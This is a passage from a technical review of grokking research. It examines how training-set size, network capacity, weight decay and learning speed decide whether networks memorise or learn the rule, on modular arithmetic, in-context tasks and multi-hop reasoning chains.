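These experiments established that more data shortens the delay, without a general formula for how much. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, estimated one from 384 configurations. They cover addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, three network widths, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, and training sets of 30%, 50%, 70% and 97% of the table. Each network trained once, for up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% accuracy on new equations, and for those Kataria fitted

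T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where T is the number of steps until the network reaches that accuracy, H is its width, D the fraction of the table in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. Doubling the data divides the time by 2^2.04, or about four. Doubling the width divides it by only 1.2.

Each step in these runs uses the whole training set, so steps and epochs are the same and the exponent is identical in either unit. Doubling the data quarters the number of steps needed, but each step takes about twice the computation because it processes twice as many examples. The total number of examples processed therefore halves.

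The exponent for data is fairly stable. It is −1.95 for addition alone and −2.12 for division, and it stays between −1.88 and −2.15 when the accuracy threshold for generalising varies from 85% to 99%. The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T, or 82% with interaction terms for the settings. When Kataria left out one data fraction at a time and predicted T for it from the rest, using the formula with interaction terms, the typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was off by a factor of more than 2.6.

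The networks are multilayer perceptrons, not transformers. They have no attention and receive both numbers at once, and Kataria notes that nobody has yet measured the corresponding exponent for attention-based networks. The main fit also excludes the 59 runs that never generalised. If most of them had little data, the true dependence on data is steeper than in the formula.

Power and colleagues' transformers showed a much steeper dependence near the threshold. They took five to eight times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%, whereas an exponent of −2.04 gives a factor of only 1.45. The two studies used different tasks and networks, but they also covered different ranges of data. Kataria's smallest training sets were 30% of the table, about where the steep part of the earlier curve begins. A power law also can't represent a threshold, since it gives a finite time for any amount of data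 above zero. The formula is best read as a description of networks that have comfortably enough data, and it can't be used to find the minimum they need.

Kataria proposes a sharp boundary in weight decay. Nearly every network with a coefficient of 1.0 or more generalised, and Kataria claims that below 1.0 generalisation is "structurally suppressed" however long training lasts. The results don't fit this claim well. Only 192 of the 384 configurations had a coefficient of 1.0 or 3.0, so at least 105 of the 297 that generalised were below the boundary. At 0.1, the weakest setting, just under 60% of the runs generalised. One division network with that coefficient generalised in all five repeat runs, after about 13,000 steps on average. Weak decay evidently makes generalisation slower and less reliable, but it is unclear whether the networks that hadn't generalised within 150,000 steps would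 have done so with more training.

Running each configuration only once makes this worse near any boundary. Kataria repeated ten configurations five times each and reports that T varied by at most 18% between repeats, but the accompanying table includes a configuration where it varied by 68%. That configuration also failed to generalise in one of its five runs, although its coefficient of 3.0 was well inside the supposedly safe region.

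Other work from 2026 also puts the boundary elsewhere or treats it as gradual. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with only 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 from 80% of the table. It generalised in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 27% with a coefficient of 0.01 and in 90% with 0.1. It never generalised with a coefficient of 1.0, the value at which Kataria's networks become reliable. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) fits a smooth curve for the probability of grokking to 210 runs with different weight decay strengths. This is a better way to locate a boundary because it doesn't assume the boundary is sharp, and it would also work for training set size.

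### How sharp the threshold is

Published critical sizes for modular addition disagree, even between similar networks. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the critical size at 25% of all possible input pairs and describe generalisation as impossible at or below it. They trained one-layer transformers for up to 30,000 iterations. The table shows one of their results, for addition modulo 107, beside the results for addition modulo 113.

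| Experiment | Training equations | Share of table | Accuracy on new equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, starting with the rule | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | About 70% |
| Zhu and colleagues, random start | 1,500 | 12% | Below 50% |
| Varma and colleagues, random start, one run | 1,532 | 12% | 100% after about 18 million epochs |
| Zhu and colleagues, random start | 2,000 | 16% | Near 100% after a few thousand steps |
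| Varma and colleagues, random start, one run | About 2,000 | 16% | About 70% |
| Singh and colleagues, random start | About 2,290 | 20% | No generalisation after 30,000 iterations |

The network that generalised from 12% of its table refutes the general claim that generalising is "impossible" below 25%, though it took about 600 times as many steps as Singh and colleagues allowed. Training time can't explain all the results in the table, however. Zhu and colleagues' model generalised quickly from 2,000 equations, while some of Varma and colleagues' networks were stuck for millions of epochs with about as many. Both groups used one-layer transformers with the same width, learning rate and weight decay. Details that neither group set out to study, such as the exact architecture or the random starting weights, must matter a lot in this range.

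Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalise with less data than their own threshold. They first trained a teacher network on addition modulo 113 until it generalised. A second network then learned addition modulo 107 from 20% of its addition table, partly by imitating the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible answers. It generalised quickly, even without weight decay. It had the same number of examples as the failed runs, but the teacher's probabilities gave it more information about each example than the answer alone. The critical amount of data therefore depends on the kind of training signal.

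There is also a theoretical reason not to treat 25% as a constant. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, showed that when networks with a single hidden layer learn addition modulo M, a number of examples proportional to M log M is enough to preserve the features that generalise. The whole table has M² entries, so the share needed shrinks roughly as (log M)/M. Going from M = 23 to M = 127 should increase the number of examples needed about 8.5 times and reduce the share by a factor of about 3.6. Tian's experiments, averaged over 20 random starts, follow this prediction closely and show a clear jump in accuracy at the boundary.

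In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a related result that treats early and late training separately. At first the weights barely move, and the network in effect compares each new input with its training inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network in this state keeps a large error on addition modulo p unless it has seen a constant fraction of the addition table. Once the weights have moved further, about p^(5/3) examples can be enough, and this share of the table shrinks as p grows. The formula differs from Tian's but doesn't contradict it, because both give sufficient amounts of data, not necessarily the minimum. If the proof carries over to transformers, the amount of data a network needs falls during training, which fits the long delays near the threshold.

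Near the boundary between memorising and generalising, the learning rate can determine which one a network does. Tian's networks, trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 127, generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. Tian argues that both solutions are stable at data sizes near the boundary, and that large steps can move the network too far from the generalising solution to converge to it.

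There is good evidence for a sharp threshold in a network that already has the rule, at least on modular arithmetic with weight decay. For a network that starts from random weights, the threshold is a range of training-set sizes in which generalising becomes more likely and much faster. On addition modulo 113, that range includes at least 1,500 to 2,050 equations, and its position shifts with the training budget, the learning rate, the size of the table and the network. A useful estimate would give the share of random starts that generalise at each training-set size within a stated number of steps, but most published estimates omit this.

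A task with several steps may have more than one threshold. On the two-operation task, pair-level memorisation lies between the lookup table and the rule, and the efficiency argument excludes intermediate solutions of this kind. By the logic of that argument, pair-level memorisation becomes less efficient when the training set gains a new pair of operations, but not when it gains another example of a familiar pair. More examples of the same pairs could therefore make a network give up its lookup table without ever making the single operations more efficient to learn than the pairs.

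## Does the model run out of room to memorise, or does it learn the rule first?

The slow-then-fast PrOntoQA curve would be explained either by the model running out of room to memorise or by it learning the rule first. The two explanations make different predictions for a network large enough to store all its training answers. Such a network should memorise the answers if the outcome depends on capacity, but it may learn the rule with most of its capacity still unused if the outcome depends on which solution it learns faster. The separate efficiency argument from weight decay concerns which solution a network ends up with after long training, not which one it reaches first.

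### Measuring capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training transformers on strings without any pattern. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a whole string 704 bits. A network can predict such a string better than chance only if it has stored something about it, and the amount stored is

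bits memorised = N × S × log₂ V − code length,

where N is the number of strings, S their length and V the size of the vocabulary. The code length is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities that the trained network gives to the correct tokens. It is the size to which a compression program could shrink the data with the network's help. A token with a probability of 1/2,048 costs the full 11 bits, so the network has stored nothing about it. At a probability of 1/2 it costs one bit, so the network has stored ten.

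Morris and colleagues trained networks with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on data sets of many sizes. Each network memorised small data sets completely. As the data grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add to what the networks memorised.

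The figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data. Training time also affected it. On 8 million strings, one network had stored about 2 million bits when training stopped, compared with about 3.6 million on smaller sets. It had seen each string only about 256 times, over a million steps in batches of 2,048, and Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have raised the total. So although the experiment was designed to measure capacity, training time limited the network first on the largest data set. A network can also leave examples unlearned when it has plenty of room, as the networks in *Capacity Matters* did on their smaller sets.

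### What happens when the data no longer fits

The main evidence for a capacity limit comes from a second experiment by Morris and colleagues on web text. The error on new text grew as the training set approached the network's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. They suggest the error may have fallen because a network that can't store every example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise.

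The timing fits that explanation well, but the same turn appeared on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise. This is probably because the measure of error heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. A network that has memorised nearly all its training strings is likely to make many such predictions on new strings. When it has too many strings to store, it has to spread its probabilities more evenly, which lowers the error on new strings without teaching it any rule. Part of the improvement on text could have the same cause. Accuracy on new questions, as in the PrOntoQA experiment, is less affected because it doesn't depend on confidence.

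In the two-operation task, whether a network runs out of room depends on what it stores. If the answers to 900,000 whole sequences were arbitrary, they would carry about 6 million bits and fill 1.7 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, so a small transformer could run out of room for them. At the same rate, the 8,700-bit lookup table would fit in 2,400 parameters, and the network in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking could hold it more than a hundred times over. A shortage of room might therefore make a network stop storing whole sequences, but it is a poor explanation for moving from the lookup table to the rule.

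### Timing the two solutions separately

To test the speed explanation, Song and Ye measured how long transformers take to memorise and how long they take to learn a rule. They used division modulo a prime p, which has p(p − 1) possible equations, and trained on half of them. Their networks had two layers and one attention head, and they varied the width. The main experiment covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random starts for each network size. It had four steps:

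1. They estimated capacity with random data, as Morris and colleagues had, and found 0.785 bits per parameter.
2. They trained each network on as many random examples as the division task had training equations, so that the labels carried the same amount of information. The memorisation time is the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 99%.
3. They trained the same networks on division. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until accuracy on unseen equations reached 99%.
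4. They compared the network size at which the two times are equal with the size at which grokking began.

Their capacity figure is far below 3.6, probably because they used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Capacity in this sense depends on both the network and how it is trained.

Memorisation time depended mostly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

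memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs.

For p = 113, half the table contains 6,328 equations. Song and Ye count log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits per label, because the vocabulary has 113 numbers and two symbols. The labels therefore carry about 43,300 bits, enough to fill about 55,000 parameters. Larger networks use a smaller share of their capacity to store the labels and memorise them faster.

| Share of capacity filled, f | Parameters | Epochs to memorise, from the fitted formula |
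|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 552,000 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 276,000 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 138,000 | 1,030 |

In a network of fixed size, f is proportional to the number of examples. Doubling the data from f = 0.1 to f = 0.2 triples the memorisation time, and doubling it again multiplies the time by nine. These times are in epochs, so longer epochs alone don't explain the slowdown.

The formula works well at low f. Separate runs with p = 113 took an average of 17 epochs at f = 0.036, where the formula gives 18, and 814 at f = 0.378, where it gives 802. But at f = 0.486, two runs took more than 10,000 epochs, about four times as long as the formula gives, and at 0.56 and 0.60 no run finished within 30,000. The formula underestimates these times partly because Song and Ye fitted it only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs. In practice, these networks were almost unable to memorise labels that would have filled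 little more than half their estimated capacity. In that range, it is hard to tell whether a network fails because it memorises too slowly or because it has run out of room.

Song and Ye scored training accuracy with dropout active, which made the times longer. Scoring without dropout shortened them by a factor of between 2 and 14. Their control also randomised the inputs as well as the labels, so the labels are not its only difference from the division task.

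Song and Ye suggest that memorising slows down because adjusting the weights for one example disturbs others. Suppose protecting each of n stored examples blocks c of the P independent directions in which the weights can move. If those directions are random, an adjustment keeps on average (1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P) of its squared length. If the network learns at a rate proportional to what remains, training time grows as e^(nc/P), which is exponential in the number of examples per parameter. Setting c to the number of possible answers minus one gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the fitted value. Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data, and they treat interference as a candidate explanation.

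### Networks that learn the rule with room to spare

On division, networks that were too small did badly on both training equations and new ones. Larger networks generalised as soon as they fitted their training equations, and still larger ones fitted them first and generalised later. The change from immediate to delayed generalisation came at a larger size than the one where the labels just fit, which is where it should come if capacity decided. For p = 107, the labels would fit in about 49,000 parameters, but at least one of ten networks with 137,000 parameters generalised without delay. All ten showed a delay only at 145,000.

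Song and Ye define the start of grokking as the smallest size at which every run shows a delay. Across the ten primes, this size rose almost perfectly in step with the size at which the two measured times crossed (rank correlation 0.988), and was typically about 32% smaller. The crossing predicted the start of grokking better than capacity alone. However, ten primes are a small sample, and the prediction is not fully independent of the outcome because the generalisation times come from the same accuracy records as the delays.

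The definition of grokking is also very lenient, because a delay of a single epoch counts. Song and Ye fitted a second formula to the generalisation times:

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11) epochs.

With p = 113 and 138,000 parameters, the estimated time to learn the rule is about 190 epochs, against 1,030 for memorising. Networks of this size should therefore learn the rule well before they could memorise the training equations. Yet all ten runs at almost exactly this size count as grokking, though the delay between fitting the training equations and solving new ones was as short as two epochs. These networks had probably fitted their training equations mainly through the rule, while still doing slightly worse on new equations. This could explain why grokking seems to begin below the crossing size. A run with about 554,000 parameters looks more like ordinary grokking,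 with accuracy reaching 99% on the training equations at epoch 55 and on new ones at epoch 95.

### Training sets too large to memorise first

More parameters speed up both memorising and learning the rule. As f approaches zero, the memorisation time levels off at a few epochs, while the generalisation time predicted by the formula keeps falling. For a large enough table, the two curves should therefore never cross, and no network, whatever its size, should consistently memorise first.

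Song and Ye used the results for primes up to 139 to calculate where this should happen. They fitted the memorisation times again over a different range of f, with 2.94 and 15.5 in place of 12.07 and 11.1, and estimated a limit at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). When they trained networks on larger primes, the range of sizes that showed consistent grokking narrowed. Three sizes at 173 and one each at 181 and 191 still had a delay in all ten runs, but none of the tested sizes did at 193, 197 or 199, so the limit is approximate.

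The individual runs are more persuasive than the all-ten criterion. For p = 197, memorising the labels would take about 188,000 parameters, and the main set of networks ranged from 110,000 to 10 million parameters. Of the 177 runs with a clear result, 146 generalised without delay and 31 had delays of one to six epochs. For p = 199, 157 of 190 runs had no delay. Lack of room can't explain these results, because at least one network for p = 197 generalised immediately even at the largest size, which had more than fifty times the parameters needed to memorise the labels.

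Song and Ye also returned to p = 197 with fewer training equations, which changes the amount of data without changing the task. Consistent grokking reappeared, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 107,000 with 25%. The threshold fell with the amount of data, as the speed explanation predicts, because less data makes memorising faster. The 107,000 figure is harder to explain this way. At that size, the labels would fill about 88% of the network's capacity, and the slow runs at p = 113 suggest that memorising random labels at such a load is practically impossible. The networks had more likely learned part of the rule and memorised what it didn't yet cover, a mixture that timing each solution separately can't capture.

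### How two steady trends can make a curve turn

A memorisation time that rises with the amount of data and a generalisation time that falls are enough to produce a slow-then-fast curve. The table below illustrates this with calculated times, not experimental results. It assumes that a network with 200,000 parameters learns division modulo 113 and fits its training set as soon as it has either memorised the set or learned the rule. The memorisation times come from the first formula above. The second formula gives 124 epochs to learn the rule from half of the possible equations. The table assumes that this time is inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, which is close to the exponent that Kataria found in simpler networks. The last column assumes batches of 512 equations.

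| Share of table used for training | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to learn the rule | Epochs until fitted | Steps until fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41 | 775 | 41 | 210 |
| 30% | 76 | 344 | 76 | 610 |
| 40% | 140 | 194 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 259 | 124 | 124 | 1,610 |
| 60% | 478 | 86 | 86 | 1,290 |
| 70% | 882 | 63 | 63 | 1,130 |

As the training set grows, the time to fit it rises and then falls, although the time needed for each solution, memorising or learning the rule, changes in only one direction. The network never runs out of room, since even with 70% of the table the labels would fill only 39% of its capacity. With 20%, it would memorise after 41 epochs and could learn the rule much later, which would be grokking. With 60%, it would fit the training equations by learning the rule, so accuracy on new equations would be high straight away. Fitting time peaks at 40% of the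 table when measured in epochs and at 50% when measured in steps.

For training to take fewer steps as the data grows, as it did on PrOntoQA, the number of epochs needed to learn the rule has to fall by more than half when the data doubles. Song and Ye's formula for larger primes doesn't meet this condition. Doubling p gives about four times as many equations but reduces the generalisation time by only 27%, so the number of steps would nearly triple. Whether speed alone can explain the PrOntoQA curve therefore depends on how much faster those networks learn the rule with more data, which the curve doesn't show separately.

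Batch size could also move the turn. In a separate analysis, Song and Ye found that using the whole training set at every step reduced the exponent for memorising from 17.6 to 7.2. Memorising would then slow down much less as the data grew, and the turn would come later if nothing else changed.

A capacity limit could produce almost the same table if the memorisation time became infinite at some amount of data and the network had to learn the rule from there on. The shape of the curve is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test is to change how quickly the network learns one solution without changing its capacity.

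### Changing the speed without changing the room

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) made this kind of change in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. In-context learning means using information in the current input to work out how to continue it, without changing the weights. Their inputs came from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of K fixed chains with ten states, and the network had to predict the next state. It could store all K chains, recognise which one had produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities. Alternatively, it could count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains that did not appear in training.

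The networks memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94 and learned to count when there were more. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already proposed that such a threshold depends on how fast a network memorises relative to how fast it learns the rule. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the training of the counting mechanism without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorising by labelling each sequence with its chain, and the threshold rose tenfold. Both results match the proposal's predictions, but the first is cleaner evidence because the threshold rose while the network's capacity stayed the same.

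Chance also played a part near the threshold. Of 64 networks with different random starts, each trained on 94 chains, some learned to count early and others had not done so after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute this difference to a feedback effect, in which the mechanism that predicts better early in training gains influence over the output, so training improves it more than the other.

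The experiments also showed signs of a capacity limit at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, networks first learned to count and later switched to memorising. For K chains, the wait before the switch grew roughly as (7,000 − K)^(−2), so it would become infinite at the upper threshold. The share of chains that networks memorised pointed to a similar limit of about 5,000. In a simplified network, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions lowered the limit tenfold. The limit therefore seems to come from retrieving the stored chains, not from the total number of bits the weights can hold. The evidence for this upper limit is weaker than for the lower threshold, because both estimates are extrapolations.

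Image generators show a similar combination. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models that were not transformers on between 128 and 32,768 small pictures of faces. A model with 4 million parameters produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began to reproduce its training pictures only after about 300 steps for each picture in the set, or 3 million steps for 10,000 pictures. The delay still grew in proportion to the data when every step used the whole training set, so it didn't come from seeing each picture less often. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that a model would never memorise a training set above a certain size, which depends on the model, because it isn't expressive enough to fit every picture.

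Making these models larger sped up memorising and learning the rule by the same factor, so model size hardly changed the amount of data at which the two take equally long. On modular division, extra parameters sped up memorising more than they sped up learning the rule, at least around the size where grokking began. Whether a larger network needs more data to learn the rule first may therefore depend on the task.

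### Trading fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between memorising and generalising as a balance between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. The paper compares a network with two ideal predictors. In one task, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the proportions of the colours. The memorising predictor knows the urns used in training and works out which of them the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor assumes any mixture is possible and relies on the balls drawn so far.

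To place a trained network h between the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G, they compute

relative distance = ½ × (1 + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M)),

where d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The result is 0 if the network's predictions match the generalising predictor and 1 if they match the memorising one. This is more informative than a single accuracy score, because it compares the network's predictions with what each strategy would predict on the same inputs.

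Their theory gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after N training steps:

log-odds = γN^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

L_G and L_M are the average errors of the generalising and memorising predictors on training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated from the compressed size of their code and data. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler generalising predictor. As N grows, lower training error counts for more, and the network can switch to the memorising predictor. Adding training tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and delays the switch, and this delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

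The theory closely reproduced the networks' predictions with only the three constants α, β and γ fitted for each setting, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. On a regression task, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorised more. The theory accounts for this with a penalty on complexity that shrinks as networks widen, so it needs no fixed limit on capacity. The close match doesn't show that speed is unimportant, because the formula describes which predictor a network resembles at each point in training, and several mechanisms could lead to the same balance.

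In-context tasks differ from multi-step ones in what the network can memorise. A network in these experiments stores chains or urns and recognises them in sequences it has never seen, whereas a network that memorises modular division stores answers to particular questions. The in-context tasks also don't require the network to combine familiar operations in a new order. The threshold of 94 is a number of chains, not of training examples, and can't be used to estimate a threshold for PrOntoQA or the two-operation task.

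Knowing the possible chains improves predictions on the training data, so longer training can turn a network that generalises into one that memorises. In grokking, longer training has the opposite effect. On modular division, the rule already gives the right answer to every training equation, so memorising has little or no advantage in fit. If L_G and L_M are equal in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, only the complexity term remains, and it favours the rule once the stored answers are more complex than the rule, however long training lasts. This is close to what the efficiency argument predicts, and neither explains the delay in grokking.

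### The rule needs room too

On k-hop questions, a network needs capacity to store the facts even if it applies the rule, so too little capacity can hurt both memorisation and rule use. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on artificial collections of facts. They then tested the networks on facts that had not appeared in training but followed from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The networks had to pick the right answer from ten options.

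Performance improved with network size up to a point. Larger networks could do equally well at their peak during training, but could get worse if training continued for a long time. Spare capacity was therefore not harmful in itself, and stopping training earlier could avoid the decline. More training facts improved performance and raised the minimum network size needed for the best result.

At that smallest size, the networks could reason over at most about 0.008 bits per parameter, several hundred times less than the storage capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues' bits measure the uncertainty of a search through the connected facts, however, not how many answers the weights hold. Still, a network can evidently be too small to reason over facts that it can easily store. Shrinking a network is an unreliable way to make it learn the rule instead of memorising on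 multi-hop tasks, because it may lose the ability to chain facts before it runs out of room to store answers.

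## How much more data do longer reasoning chains need?

Yao and colleagues measured how the number of training examples a network needs depends on the number of reasoning steps. They trained the same network on questions that chain two, three or four facts about invented people. On their larger data set, the network needed about ten times as many training questions to chain four facts as to chain three. Other training methods and network designs make it possible to learn longer chains with far fewer questions, so this increase isn't a fixed property of such tasks.

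### Budgets and accuracies

The network was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers, and was trained from random weights. Its training set contained a profile of each person, which listed all the facts about them, and a random selection of questions, all of the same length. The smaller data set has 250 people and 10 relations, and the larger has 500 people and 20 relations. In both, every question starts from someone in the lowest of the five tiers.

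With 20,000 two-hop questions from the larger set, or 4,000 from the smaller one (80% of those possible), the network answered more than 99% of the held-out questions correctly. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, it did little better than guessing. Yao and colleagues therefore used these numbers as base budgets and multiplied them by up to 100. Training lasted 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four-hop questions in the larger set. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs. A dash means the budget exceeds the number of possible questions.

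| Questions | ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hop, smaller set | 5.7 | 12.6 | 99.9 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Four-hop, smaller set | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-hop, larger set | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 94.6 | 100 | – | – |
| Four-hop, larger set | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |

Accuracy stays low over a wide range of budgets and then jumps. On four-hop questions in the larger set, it is 6.3% at 50 times the base budget and 100% at 100 times. On three-hop questions, it goes from 4.9% at five times to 94.6% at ten times. The low scores are above the 1% expected from guessing randomly among the 100 people in the answer's tier, but they don't necessarily show that the network chained any facts. The relations link people at random, so each relation leads to some people more often than others. A network that always named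 the person the last relation leads to most often would score about 4%.

More training questions also made learning faster. The network trained on 400,000 three-hop questions from the larger set reached 100% by step 5,000, while the one trained on 200,000 was at only about 10%. By then, the first network had trained on each question half as often as the second, so variety helped more than repetition.

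### A rule or a table

Yao and colleagues count a task as learned at 80% accuracy. The next table converts their budgets into numbers of questions.

| Questions | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that worked | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hop, smaller set | 50,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Four-hop, smaller set | 500,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
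| Three-hop, larger set | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four-hop, larger set | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

In the larger set, the number of training questions needed rises tenfold from three hops to four, while their share of all possible questions halves. The tested budgets were far apart, so the exact requirements are uncertain, but the share still fell. Three-hop questions needed more than 12.5% of the possible questions, because 100,000 questions, which is 12.5%, were too few. Four-hop questions needed at most 12.5%.

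A network that only memorised answers would need to see nearly all of the answer table, whatever the chain length, to do well on random questions. The four-hop network had seen an eighth of the table and made almost no mistakes on the rest, so it must have been chaining stored facts. Four-hop questions draw on 8,000 facts and three-hop questions on 6,000, but the profiles state all of these facts. The extra 1.8 million questions therefore helped training find a way to combine them, and weren't needed to supply missing ones.

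The network also does not seem to have run out of room for the answers. Each of the two million answers is one of 100 people, so together they contain about 13 million bits. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the answers would fill about 3% of its capacity. Yao and colleagues also trained larger versions, with up to 770 million parameters, on the smaller data set. These needed the same amounts of data as the small network, five times the base amount for three hops and 20 times for four. If the small network switched to the rule because it ran out of room, a network six times as large should have needed many more questions before it switched.

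### Why longer chains cost more

A longer chain contains more facts and allows many more combinations of relations. The larger set has 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three relations and 20⁴ = 160,000 of four. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues kept the questions at four hops and limited the first and second relations to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 options each. With one option for each, the baseline of 20,000 training questions was enough. The number needed rose rapidly with the number of options, reaching 2 million with all 20. They conclude that longer chains need more data mainly because there are more relation combinations, rather than because each chain contains more facts.

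The experiment clearly shows that the number of combinations matters. It is less convincing about the number of facts, because fixing the first two relations also effectively shortens the chain. If every question begins with the instructor's teacher, the network can store that person directly for each of the 100 starting people and then look up only two more facts. This is the same shortcut as pair-level memorisation on the two-operation task. A cleaner test would compare four-hop questions that have five relations at each step with two-hop questions that have 25, since both allow 625 combinations.

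Training on nearly every sequence isn't enough either. At the base budget, the training questions contain at most an eighth of the 160,000 sequences, so most four-hop test questions use a sequence absent from training. At 50 times the base budget, each sequence occurs about six times on average and nearly all occur at least once, but accuracy is only 6.3%.

### Is the growth exponential?

Yao and colleagues describe the growth in data as exponential, meaning that each extra hop multiplies the data needed by a similar factor. They plot the smallest successful budgets on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth gives a straight line. But there are only three chain lengths, and the two-hop budget may not be the minimum, because they tried nothing smaller. The other two thresholds lie between a budget that failed and one that worked, so going from three hops to four multiplies the data needed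 by somewhere between 5 and 20 in the larger set, and between 2 and 10 in the smaller one.

Growth slower than exponential also fits these results. If the number of questions rose with the eighth power of the chain length, the larger set would need about 7,800 questions for two hops, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. All three figures are compatible with the experiment. Exponential growth is still a natural guess, because the number of relation sequences multiplies by 20 with each hop, but establishing it would require testing more chain lengths and more closely spaced training-set sizes.

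The fixed number of training steps makes the thresholds harder to interpret. In the network that learned four-hop questions from 2 million examples, the mechanisms that look up the bridge entities appeared at around step 17,000. On modular arithmetic, Kataria found that halving the data roughly quadruples the time to generalise. If the same held here, a network with 1 million questions would need about 68,000 steps to develop them, but its run ended at 40,000. The jump from 6.3% to 100% could then reflect a gradual slowdown in learning as the data shrinks, with training ending before the smaller run could generalise. The thresholds are best read as the amount of data needed to learn the task within 20,000 or 40,000 steps.

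Longer chains still needed more data after pretraining on ordinary text. On the larger set, pretrained GPT-2 small needed the same two data budgets as the network without pretraining. On the smaller set, it needed larger budgets than that network, at 10 and 50 times the base. Yao and colleagues suspect that untuned settings and an older way of encoding positions held the pretrained model back. They ran each of these experiments only once, as they did those with larger networks.

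### Starting with short chains

Training on short chains before long ones, known as a curriculum, reduced the number of long questions needed. Yao and colleagues started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, keeping the total number of training steps the same as before. On the larger set, three-hop questions needed twice the base budget instead of ten times, and four-hop questions needed five times instead of 100 times.

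The savings shrink if we count the short questions as training data. The three-hop curriculum used 32,000 two-hop questions, and the four-hop curriculum added 100,000 three-hop questions.

| Target, larger set | Questions without a curriculum | Target questions with it | All questions with it | Reduction in all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hop | 200,000 | 40,000 | 72,000 | 2.8 times |
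| Four-hop | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 232,000 | 8.6 times |

The order of the questions mattered a great deal. When Yao and colleagues mixed the same short and long questions from the start, the data requirement on the larger set stayed at 10 and 100 times the base budget. Mixing helped more on the smaller set, where it roughly halved the requirement. They made sure that no short training question was part of a longer test question, so the network couldn't build on a stored two-hop answer.

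Theory suggests that training on short chains should help. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task with k reshufflings in the prompt and k hidden ones that the network has to learn. A transformer with about log₂ k layers can represent the solution. But if the training data contain only full-length chains, either the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow exponentially with k for a broad class of learning methods used to model gradient descent. With chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, both grow only polynomially. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that a method that builds long chains out of shorter ones needs a number of examples that grows more slowly than any power of the chain length.

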